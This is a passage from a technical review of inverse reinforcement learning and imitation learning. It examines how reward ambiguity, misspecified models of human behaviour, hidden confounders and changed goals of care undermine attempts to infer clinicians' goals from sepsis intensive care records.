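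$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

$R$ lists the reward in each state. $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action $a$, and $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state under the policy. The inequality means that departing from the policy once cannot lead to states with higher value on average.

Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, satisfies this condition. It makes every action equally good, so it fits any record of behaviour and gives no basis for choosing between treatments. The maximum-entropy model rules out a constant reward whenever doctors favour one treatment, because it predicts even choices under such a reward.

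Other ambiguities remain in both models. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, including those of death and discharge, changes no decision in any environment. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best either. At a fixed temperature, doubling the rewards would raise the use of fluid from 73% to 88%, but doubling the temperature as well cancels the effect. The unknown scale matters when researchers combine the inferred reward with other terms. Festor and colleagues added a 30-point penalty for hazardous doses to the AI Clinician's reward. If the same penalty were combined with an inferred reward, it could be enormous or trivial, because the inferred reward's units are arbitrary.

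A more serious ambiguity comes from potential-based shaping, the method of Ng, Harada and Russell for rewarding progress without changing the goal. It lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by that state's score $\Phi(s)$:

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Reward shaping gives each state a score, then adds the discounted score of the next state to the reward and subtracts the score of the current one. The differences in value between actions stay the same, so the choices do too. Because the scores can be arbitrary, infinitely many shaped rewards fit the record exactly as well as the true one.

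These rewards rank all policies the same way as long as nothing changes, but can rank them differently under a different discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with a choice between a direct route and a detour. Suppose doctors can send patients home directly or via another ward. We add 99 points for moving a patient to the ward and subtract 100 when the patient leaves it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the later loss counts as 99 and the two cancel. With a factor of 0.95, it counts as only 95, so the detour gains 4 points. Larger adjustments of this kind would fit the record equally well and could reverse any preference between the two routes.

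Two rewards that explain a doctor's choices equally well can also favour different choices once a treatment's effects change. Suppose a drug cures half of the patients and damages the kidneys of the other half. A reward of +10 for a cure and −4 for kidney damage averages 3. So does a reward of −4 for a cure and +10 for kidney damage, and both explain why a doctor gives the drug. If a new version cures 90% and damages the kidneys of the rest, its average is 8.6 under the first reward and −2.6 under the second. We can reject the second reward by common sense, but not from the doctor's use of the original drug. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models of a demonstrator's behaviour can guarantee that the inferred reward leads to the best policy once the discount factor or the effects of actions change, even if the model describes the demonstrator perfectly.

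Kang describes a standard remedy from economics, assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state. For example, researchers might set the reward for giving no treatment to zero, which rules out arbitrary scores. But they can't confirm from the record that zero is right. If doctors find it distressing to withhold treatment, zero is wrong, and the error will distort the estimates of the other rewards.

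### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how much more an observer could learn by choosing the environments in which a person acts. In one of their examples, someone in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. These paths don't show whether another square, y, is also worth something to this person. The experimenter then adds walls. If the person goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, y must have some value, and the experimenter can roughly estimate it from the distances.

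An experimenter who could set every transition would need few experiments to determine a person's rewards. The person's choices between pairs of states reveal the best and the worst. For every other state, the experimenter offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the person switches give the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so for 750 states, as in the AI Clinician, fewer than 30 experiments would determine every reward to within 0.01.

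Inferring goals from behaviour in only one environment can produce large errors. Amin and Singh simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They tried 100 mazes, each on its own, with various settings, and even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

Experimenters cannot control how septic patients respond to drugs, although a new drug or a shortage sometimes changes which treatments are available. The method also assumes that the person acts optimally in every environment. Without that assumption, a surprising choice may reflect a mistake rather than a goal.

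### A goal, a false belief or a habit

In a hypothetical example, a doctor gives fluid to 90% of the patients in some state and a vasopressor to the other 10%. The vasopressor saves 2 more patients in every hundred than fluid does, but gives 10 more an irregular heart rhythm. One point of reward corresponds to one percentage point of survival, and the temperature is 1. Odds of 9 to 1 then mean that the doctor values fluid 2.2 points more highly, since $\log 9$ is about 2.2.

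The doctor may know all these figures and have the *goal* of avoiding irregular heart rhythms as well as improving survival. This goal fits the record if the doctor gives each percentage point of irregular rhythms as much weight as 0.42 points of survival, because 10 × 0.42 − 2 = 2.2. Or the doctor may care only about survival but have a *false belief* that vasopressors lower it by 2.2 percentage points. The doctor may also be following a *habit* of giving fluid nine times out of ten, without weighing the consequences.

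Now a new vasopressor arrives that saves 2 more patients per hundred than fluid and doesn't affect heart rhythm. Suppose that the doctor with the false belief distrusts it as much as the old one. The maximum-entropy formula, or the habit, then predicts:

| Explanation | Fluid in the record | New drug, once available | Fluid (without the new drug) after the doctor learns the true survival figures |
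|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| False belief | 90% | 9% | 12% |
| Habit | 90% | 0% | 90% |

Offering the new drug and showing the doctor the survival figures would distinguish between these explanations, but the original record can't.

Which explanation is true matters even before the new drug arrives. A program that serves the doctor's goals should keep giving fluid if the doctor wants to avoid irregular heart rhythms, but switch to the old vasopressor if the doctor only wants patients to survive. If the doctor acts from habit, the record provides no guidance. A standard algorithm assumes the doctor knows what the treatments do, so it would misread the doctor's false belief as a wish to avoid irregular heart rhythms. The program would then keep giving fluid, and 2 more patients in every hundred would die than if it had switched to the vasopressor, as the doctor would have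 wanted.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even unlimited observation can't identify a person's goal without further assumptions. They split a person into a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including skill, mistakes and habits. An observer sees only the policy that results:

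$$\pi=p(R)$$

They assume that the observer already knows this policy perfectly for every possible situation. In the example, the observer would already know what the doctor does with the new drug and what the doctor does after learning the survival figures, so further tests would add nothing.

Even then, behaviour determines only which pairs of planner and reward are possible. Any reward can be paired with any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce the observed policy. A doctor who adopts the new drug might therefore be following a more complicated habit that happens to include adopting it.

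One alternative explanation reverses the goal. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A doctor who wants to save patients and is fairly good at it behaves exactly like one who wants them to die but makes mistakes that lead to the same actions. Nobody would believe the second description, but the doctor's behaviour can't rule it out, and a program that acted on it would try to kill patients. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a program does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

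Preferring simple explanations is not enough to identify a person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of planner and reward that produces the policy must contain enough information to reconstruct it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code turn the policy into a complete explanation, such as that the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy, or that they get one point for each action the policy prescribes and always take the action that earns the point. These empty explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be. Reversing the signs of the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the opposite goal is about as simple as the real one.

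The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short. One could invent a language that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character, but only by already knowing that explanation. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes the empty explanations above, but not others that divide the complexity more evenly. It also doesn't exclude reversing both signs, since this doesn't change either part's complexity by much.

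Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones, so preferring simplicity would count against it. A full account of human bias needs a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. The conjecture is plausible, but they can't prove it without a formal definition of a sensible explanation. The argument doesn't depend on it, because if a goal and its opposite are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to tell which one a person has.

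### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

In practice, researchers choose a behavioural model and hope it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors the common models tolerate. The model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates none. With the maximum-entropy model, a wrong temperature does not change the ranking of policies, but any other error can. A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about the effects of actions can even change which policy is best.

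That analysis counts even the smallest change in the ranking as a failure. Their 2024 paper therefore measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they rank them in the opposite order). Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can put the inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. Two demonstrators who behave almost identically can also have rewards almost 1 apart. For example, someone who cares very slightly about saving patients and someone who very slightly prefers them to die would both choose nearly at random.

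These are worst cases, and one bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail the test. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a worst case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

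They then show that the error is limited if the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards strongly enough as the reward's parameters $\theta$ change. If $c$ measures this curvature, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\hat\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred parameters. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the demonstrator's true probabilities $\pi^*$ are from the model's $\hat\pi$, and is zero when they are equal. So a better model of the demonstrator lowers the upper bound on this error.

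The guarantee can still be too loose to help. Hong and colleagues give a formula for the largest divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. If the model's discount factor is 0.99 and the demonstrator's is 0.95, with 25 actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives 4,000. If a model predicts that a doctor will give fluid half the time, but the doctor gives it 90% of the time, the divergence is only 0.37.

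Their experiments are more encouraging. In small grids, they simulated people who underestimated the role of chance or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a game called Lunar Lander, they simulated people who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. They also recorded 10 real players, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model moved closer to the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

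But each experiment by Hong and colleagues had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the analysis assumed that the data determined a unique reward. They could also improve their model of the players because they knew where the pad was, whereas a hospital record doesn't include what each doctor was aiming for. Skalse and Abate criticise the assumption of a unique reward. They also criticise comparing rewards by the distance between their parameters, since rewards with similar parameters can rank policies in opposite ways. Their further objection is that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often the curvature condition holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it fails.

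The two sets of results are compatible. The experiments give good reason to expect that better models of people will help in simple tasks, but the worst cases show that a good fit to behaviour does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. The worst cases are more concerning for hospital records, where the reward may have many parts and nobody knows the doctors' discount factor or beliefs.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that using the wrong model of a person's irrationality can harm reward inference much more than the irrationality itself. In simulations, an algorithm given a correct model of how a person was irrational could sometimes infer the reward better than it could from a rational person. Its performance dropped sharply when the model assumed ordinary noisy rationality instead. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a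 better one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

### Learning or assuming people's biases

Researchers could try to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from several similar tasks and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a method of this kind that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to a person's behaviour. They call it a promising first try, but starting with that planner means assuming that people are roughly rational. Researchers could also give people a known goal and record how they pursue it, but would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals.

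Recent work has mostly made rewards easier to estimate. Kang's 2025 method fits rewards to a fixed record by gradient descent, and Rawat and Rust describe neural-network methods for problems with very many states. Both works still treat the ambiguity of the reward as a basic problem that requires assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that goals are unknowable. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and illustrate the problem with a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he holds the one hand that beats hers. We could test this by watching what she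 does when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that she uses the information sensibly and that her goal stays the same.

Researchers can exclude the opposite goal by assuming only that, in every state, doctors choose the actions that best serve their goals more often than any others. Skalse and Abate prove that, under this assumption, a standard noisy-rationality model infers a reward with the correct best policy, even if the model is wrong about how often doctors choose the other actions. The doctor with the false belief violates this assumption, because that doctor most often chooses fluid when the vasopressor would save more lives. Where the assumption holds, the best policy is to do what doctors most often do in each state, which researchers can read from the record without inferring a reward.

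## Goals inferred from clinicians' records

A record that misleads researchers about which treatments work can also mislead them about what the clinicians wanted. In the earlier example of hidden severity, half the patients are severely ill, and doctors treat 90% of them but only 10% of the mildly ill. If severity is missing from the record, researchers see only that doctors treated half of their patients. For a single decision, the maximum-entropy model converts the treatment rate into a difference in reward between treating and not treating, in units of the temperature:

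$$\log\frac{0.5}{0.5}=0\ \text{(severity hidden)}\qquad \log\frac{0.9}{0.1}\approx 2.2\ \text{(severe)}\qquad \log\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx -2.2\ \text{(mild)}$$

When the records omit severity, the model infers that the doctors are indifferent to the treatment, though they weren't indifferent about any patient. When severity is included, it infers a strong preference for treating severely ill patients and an equally strong preference for leaving mildly ill ones untreated.

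Hidden severity can even reverse an inferred trade-off. Suppose researchers assume that doctors gain a reward of $w$ for each percentage point of survival and lose $c$ for the burden of treatment. The log-odds of treating are then $w\Delta-c$, where $\Delta$ is the treatment's effect on survival in percentage points. With severity recorded, $\Delta$ is 20 for severe patients and 5 for mild ones. Solving the equations for the two groups gives $c=12.5w$, so doctors act as if the burden of treatment were equivalent to a 12.5-point fall in survival. With severity hidden, treatment seems to lower survival by 21.5 points, yet doctors give it half the time, so $c=-21.5w$. Doctors now seem willing to accept 21.5 extra deaths per hundred patients for the sake of giving the treatment.

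### The tail light that the camera missed

Imitation learning copies people's actions without inferring a goal, but it has the same problem. In the severity example, a program that copied the recorded rate by tossing a coin for each patient would lower survival from about 74% to 71%.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) give a more extreme example in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. A program learns to drive from drone footage of a highway. The drivers watch the tail light of the car in front, but the drone can't see that light. In a simplified version, there are two traffic situations, and the light is on half the time in each. In one situation, the driver should accelerate only when the light is off, and in the other, only when it is on. The driver always responds correctly and earns a reward of 1.

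The footage shows only that the driver accelerates half the time in both situations. A program that copies these rates makes the right choice half the time and earns 0.5. No rule based on the recorded variables can do better, because those variables don't indicate which response is right. An observer who inferred a reward from the footage would conclude that the driver doesn't care about accelerating.

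Zhang and colleagues also work out when copying is safe. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to their effects. If researchers know only the diagram, copying is guaranteed to match the expert's results if and only if some set of recorded variables $Z$ satisfies

$$(Y\perp X\mid Z)\ \text{ in the diagram without the arrows leaving } X$$

$X$ is the action and $Y$ is the reward. Removing the arrows that leave $X$ removes the action's own effects. The condition then requires that nothing else connects the action with the reward once $Z$ is known. Copying would work if the tail light influenced the driver but didn't affect which response was right. It would also be safe if the record left out doctors' preference for vasopressors, but not if it left out patients' frailty.

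Recording more variables can make copying worse. In one of the paper's experiments, the footage also shows whether a car on the left brakes. That car's driver reacts to the same tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. A program that copied the expert using only the speed of the car in front reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards almost perfectly (a distance of 0.002, where 0 is a perfect match). When the program also used the left car's braking, the distance rose to 0.294. If the left car brakes in good weather, the tail light was probably on, so knowing about the braking links the light to the weather, and the program responds to the weather as if it were responding to the light.

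Where this condition fails, researchers can sometimes use a recorded variable through which the action has its entire effect on the reward, provided they can calculate from the data how the program's actions would change that variable. The program then tries to reproduce the expert's distribution of the variable. For sepsis, researchers would have to assume that fluids and vasopressors affect survival only through a set of recorded measurements, which would be hard to defend. Even when the method works, it matches the expert's results without revealing the expert's goal.

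Earlier parts of a trajectory may also contain traces of what the expert knew. A doctor who has recognised a severe illness may already have ordered more tests or raised the dose. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use such traces, and they distinguish what only the expert knows from disturbances that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices using their knowledge of seasonal demand, while fluctuating operating costs shift the prices without the staff knowing. The recorded action is

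$$a_t=\pi_E(s_t,u_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $u_t$ is what only the expert knows and $\varepsilon_t$ is the disturbance. If disturbances at least $k$ steps apart are independent, the history up to step $t-k$ can't predict the current one, and it can serve as an instrument. The method looks for a policy $\pi_h$, based on the history $h_t$, whose errors the older history doesn't predict:

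$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

The resulting policy is a best guess at the expert's action, given what can be inferred about $u_t$ from the history. In a simulation of ticket pricing, this policy came closest to the expert's results, while ordinary copying did about as badly as acting at random. The advantage shrank as $k$ increased to 20, because old prices carry little information about current demand. Shao and colleagues warn that their method doesn't suit every setting, especially healthcare, where hidden influences often don't simply add to the action. The method also can't recover a clinician's bedside impression if nothing in the earlier record reflects it.

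### How much information would have to be missing?

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) assume that clinicians chose well and measure how much information would have to be missing from the record for their decisions to be near-optimal. They don't try to repair the record. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If blood pressure is missing from the record, the results of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would imply that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

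Their method has two phases. It begins with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which fits one shared reward $\bar r$ to all patients using only the recorded information. It then freezes this reward and gives each patient $n$ a set of personal adjustments $z_n$:

$$r(z_n,x,a)=\bar r(x,a)+\sum_{k}\kappa(x,\mu_k)\,z_{n,k,a}$$

Here $x$ is the recorded state, and the $\mu_k$ are reference points spread over the recorded states. The function $\kappa$ is 1 when the patient's state is at the reference point and falls towards 0 with distance. Each adjustment therefore makes one action more or less attractive for one patient in one region of states. The algorithm looks for adjustments that make the recorded actions likely, and it penalises the total size of the adjustments. It counts each adjustment once per patient, so a single hidden fact that influences ten decisions isn't counted ten times.

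Freezing the shared reward keeps the second phase from improving the fit by changing everyone's goal. Another penalty keeps the predicted behaviour of a patient without adjustments close to the first phase's prediction. The average total adjustment per patient measures missing information.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks, a cancer simulator and records of intensive care patients with low blood pressure. The table gives the share of actions that the model matched. For navigation, this share counts only moves at the forks, where the right direction depended on a hidden instruction.

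| Setting | Information withheld | Shared reward only | With adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one fork | One instruction | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two forks | One instruction for both | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two forks | A separate instruction for each | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | One weakly predictive measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
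| Cancer | Drug level and growing tumour tissue | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Everything except time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | None of the recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | All but time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Everything except time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the measure increased with the amount of hidden information. Two forks that depended on the same instruction needed about as much adjustment as one fork, while two that depended on independent instructions needed more than twice as much. Away from the forks, the shared reward already matched nearly every move.

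The cancer simulator required a decision about chemotherapy each month, for up to 30 months. The adjustment grew as Benac and colleagues withheld more information from the model. It was largest where the shared reward predicted the treatment badly, such as around months 3, 9 and 22 when time was the model's only input. Seeing where the adjustment is large could help a hospital decide which parts of care to document better.

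The intensive care data came from 1,684 stays in MIMIC-IV, with about 100,000 hourly choices among no treatment, a vasopressor, fluid, and both. Giving the model all 14 clinical variables cut the average adjustment by more than half. Adding only the variables that predict treatment poorly hardly changed the adjustment, so it evidently depends on how useful the variables are, not on how many there are.

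The 90% match in intensive care is weak evidence for the method. For each stay, the algorithm fits 120 numbers (30 reference points times four actions) to only about 59 decisions, and the match is measured on those same decisions. A close match is therefore unsurprising, even with a penalty on the size of the numbers. Comparing the sizes of the adjustments within one setting is more informative, although they also depend on the temperature and other modelling choices.

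The method assumes that the demonstrators are experts. The simulated demonstrators were experts by design, so the experiments don't show what happens when people make mistakes. In the severity example, doctors leave 10% of severe patients untreated. Even if the record included severity, the method would attribute these exceptions to other missing information, although some could be mistakes. The adjustment therefore estimates how much information must be missing if the doctors were right, but it can't show whether they were.

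The method also doesn't recover the missing information. A large adjustment towards fluid means that something other than the recorded state, such as a scan, a request from the family or the doctor's habit, made fluid more likely for this patient. Benac and colleagues suggest treating a large adjustment as a reason for caution before evaluating policies on the same data. A small adjustment is more reassuring about confounding, though not about support.

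### A reward inferred for sepsis

Researchers have tried to infer clinicians' goals in several areas of intensive care. Benac and colleagues cite work by Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) on ventilation and sedation, and by Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020) on low blood pressure. For sepsis, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) used hourly records of 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III, 14.5% of whom died.

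They didn't let the algorithm search for any possible goal. They supplied up to six indicators and asked it to infer the weights:

$$r_t=\sum_i W_i\tanh(S_i)$$

$S_i$ is the change in an indicator over the hour and $W_i$ is its weight. Four indicators came from sepsis definitions: two organ-failure scores, blood pressure, and lactate, which builds up in the blood when the circulation fails. Yu and Huang added blood oxygen and clotting time because a decision-tree method ranked them as the most important for predicting death. The best-scoring combination used blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and clotting time. Yu and Huang estimated that a policy trained on this reward would lower mortality to 11.3%.

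Yu and Huang used off-policy evaluation to estimate the new policy's value, then converted that value into a mortality rate. They grouped recorded decisions by estimated value, calculated the mortality in each group, and read the new policy's mortality off the resulting curve. But healthier patients have higher values and die less often whatever their doctors do. Mortality would therefore fall as value rises even if treatment made no difference, so the curve doesn't show that a higher-value policy would save lives.

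Even a correct estimate wouldn't show that the reward is what the doctors wanted. Yu and Huang present their method as inferring clinicians' reward functions, but they included blood oxygen and clotting time because these predict death, not because doctors seemed to act on them. Their learned policy gives about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than the doctors gave. A simpler explanation than doctors pursuing the inferred reward badly is that it leaves out something they cared about or knew. The AI Clinician, which learned from the same database with a survival reward, recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so doctors gave too much by the standard of Yu and Huang's policy and too little by the standard of the AI Clinician.

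### Removing unusual treatment

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, accept that clinicians make mistakes and try to remove them before inferring the goal. They used MIMIC-IV records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, and sorted the patients' measurements into 200 states for each condition. They inferred a reward from all trajectories, ranked the trajectories by how far the treatment fell short under that reward, discarded the worst (half of them in the main analysis), and inferred the reward again from the rest. The score for a trajectory with $n$ decisions is equivalent to

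$$C=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[r_{\text{sel}}(t)-r_{\text{opt}}(t)\big]\Big)$$

where $r_{\text{sel}}$ is the expected reward of the patient's next state after the doctor's action, and $r_{\text{opt}}$ is the same for the action the first model considers best. A trajectory that always follows the model scores 1. Because the score looks only one step ahead, a treatment whose benefit comes later can count as a mistake.

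The larger problem is circularity. Suppose 100 patients are in the same recorded state. Eighty have healthy hearts and receive fluid. The other 20 have weak hearts, which the record doesn't mention, and their doctors rightly withhold fluid. The first model infers a preference for fluid of 1.4 (the log of 80/20). Discarding the lowest-ranked half removes all 20 patients with weak hearts and 30 of the others. Everyone left received fluid, so the second model infers a much stronger preference for it. The remaining data look more consistent, but the inferred goal is wrong for the 20 patients with weak hearts.

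The result would be the same whether the 20 doctors had made an error or had understood the treatment better than their colleagues, because the procedure can only find departures from the consensus.

Some evidence suggests that the ranking reflects real differences between states. After pruning, the 25 lowest-rated states for low blood pressure had much worse liver tests, with the average of one enzyme rising from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. When Bovenzi and colleagues removed trajectories at random instead, this average barely changed. But for sepsis, patients in the 25 highest-rated states were breathing 97% oxygen on average before pruning and 100% after it. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and patients on pure oxygen usually have failing lungs. It would be strange for clinicians to want this for their patients, though the result may be an artefact of how the researchers filled in missing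 measurements.

Low-ranked trajectories also tended to end in states with a low inferred reward. Rewards inferred from the same consensus determine both the ranking and the value of the final state, so this result isn't an independent check. Death in hospital is a better check, and it had no detectable link with pruning (p = 0.29 for low blood pressure and 0.51 for sepsis). One might expect more deaths among the discarded trajectories if they mostly contained bad care. But the lack of a detectable link doesn't prove that the care was good, because patients who received unusual treatment may have differed in other ways.

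The same circularity affects the paper's conclusions about inequality. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients stood to gain slightly more inferred reward from consensus treatment than White patients (a difference of 0.0098, p = 0.026). The introduction attributes this difference to sepsis, but the results show it only for low blood pressure. The difference suggests that Black patients' treatment was further from the consensus, which would be worth investigating. Bovenzi and colleagues interpret it as a sign of worse care, but the inferred reward can't show whether Black patients would have been healthier with consensus treatment.

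Jeong, Nayak and colleagues propose a similar comparison in *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024). They learn a policy from one group of sepsis patients, apply it to another, and compare the result with the treatment the second group received. Their data cover 9,306 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV and 54,594 patients from a network of 12 hospitals in New England. A difference between men and women, for instance, could come from bias or from illnesses missing from the record.

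Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate first model could discard relevant data. They suggest running it from several random starting points and removing only trajectories that always rank near the bottom. This would protect against errors that depend on the starting point, but the 20 patients with weak hearts would rank at the bottom every time and still be removed. Benac and Doshi-Velez worked on both this 2024 paper, which attributes the departures to doctors' mistakes, and the 2026 paper, which attributes the same departures to gaps in the record. Asking clinicians to review the charts without knowing which trajectories the algorithm had discarded would help distinguish mistakes from gaps, at least where somebody wrote down the reason for the treatment.

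### When the goal becomes comfort

Doctors sometimes depart from the usual treatment because the goal of care has changed. If a patient can't recover or no longer wants intensive treatment, doctors may stop vasopressors and concentrate on relieving pain and distress. The AI Clinician's data had no simple label for such patients. An algorithm that fits a single reward to the whole stay treats decisions made before and after the change as evidence of the same goal.

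Pooling patients in comfort care with those doctors are still trying to save can make doctors seem to care less about the sickest patients. Suppose that 5% of patients with moderately raised lactate are receiving comfort care, compared with 40% of those with very high lactate. Doctors give no vasopressors to patients in comfort care, but give them to 70% of the other patients in the moderate group and 95% of the others in the high group. Overall use then falls from 66.5% to 57% as lactate rises. In a maximum-entropy model, the estimated preference for vasopressors falls from 0.7 to 0.3 when all patients are included, but rises from 0.8 to 2.9 when those in comfort care are excluded.

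Ren and Liao (2026) report that the Medical Decision Transformer, a program trained on MIMIC-III, recommended less vasopressor as lactate rose. Their paper for the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, describes an audit in which they altered patients' measurements and compared the program's response with sepsis guidelines. A second program, which combined conservative Q-learning with other safeguards, responded in a physiologically consistent way. Ren and Liao call the copying of harmful patterns, such as the withdrawal of treatment in comfort care, "toxic mimicry", and argue that standard scores can't detect it.

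The argument that off-policy evaluation won't penalise a program for copying doctors' withdrawals of treatment is right about scores that measure agreement with doctors, because the program agrees with the doctors who made those decisions. The argument is weaker for fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts reward. If the reward is survival, this method could penalise withdrawal, provided the record contained enough similar patients whose treatment continued.

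The audit itself treats survival as the goal. A program that gave vasopressors to everyone with high lactate could pass it while overriding the wishes of patients who had chosen comfort care. To treat patients with either goal properly, a program would need data on each patient's current goal, such as a recorded decision to limit treatment.

### Rewards from discharge summaries

Doctors' notes often explain such decisions. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, learned a reward from the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each summary and rated the patient's course from 1 (a sudden death that doctors might have prevented) to 5 (survival with a good recovery). It also rated how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment, so that uninformative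 summaries would count for less. Tan and colleagues then trained a reward model to give higher totals to stays with higher ratings:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}},\qquad R(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$$

The left side is the probability that stay $\tau_i$ went better than stay $\tau_j$. The method uses how each stay turned out as evidence, so unlike ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, it doesn't assume that doctors usually choose well.

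Three clinicians rated 150 of the summaries, and the language model's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another's (0.91 against 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the clinicians and the model all used the researchers' five-point scale, so the test shows that the model can apply the scale but doesn't show whether the scale captures what clinicians or patients want.

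The learned reward contained information about recovery. Its correlation with days alive and free of organ support in the first week was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a reward based only on mortality. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the ratings between patients and repeated the training, the correlations fell almost to zero. However, the reward penalised higher doses in less severely ill patients. This may partly reflect confounding, because patients who are about to deteriorate tend to receive more drugs.

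Tan and colleagues tested the resulting policy by checking whether patients did worse when their doctors departed from it. The odds of death were about 1.6 times as high for each standard-deviation increase in disagreement, about the same as for a policy trained on mortality. Disagreement with their policy was more strongly associated with slower recovery than disagreement with the mortality-trained policy was. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

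This resembles the U-shaped plots that Gottesman and colleagues criticised, although Tan and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were at the start and found no consistent pattern for a random policy. The adjustment doesn't account for patients who deteriorated later and therefore received more treatment. The policy's strongest result was that departures from it were associated with heavier use of fluids and vasopressors. This is partly arithmetic, because if a policy usually recommends low doses, most large departures from it will be high doses. Tan and colleagues say their results are associations and don't establish cause and effect.

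The summaries could have helped identify patients whose goal had changed, but the rating instructions count that change as a poor result. In the instructions given to the language model, a move to hospice or comfort care strongly favours a rating of 3, the lowest for a survivor, and every patient who dies gets a 1 or a 2. A patient who asks for comfort care and dies peacefully in hospital therefore ranks below one who survives permanently dependent on a ventilator, even if both would have chosen the peaceful death.

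## Which clinical warnings apply to other records of human behaviour

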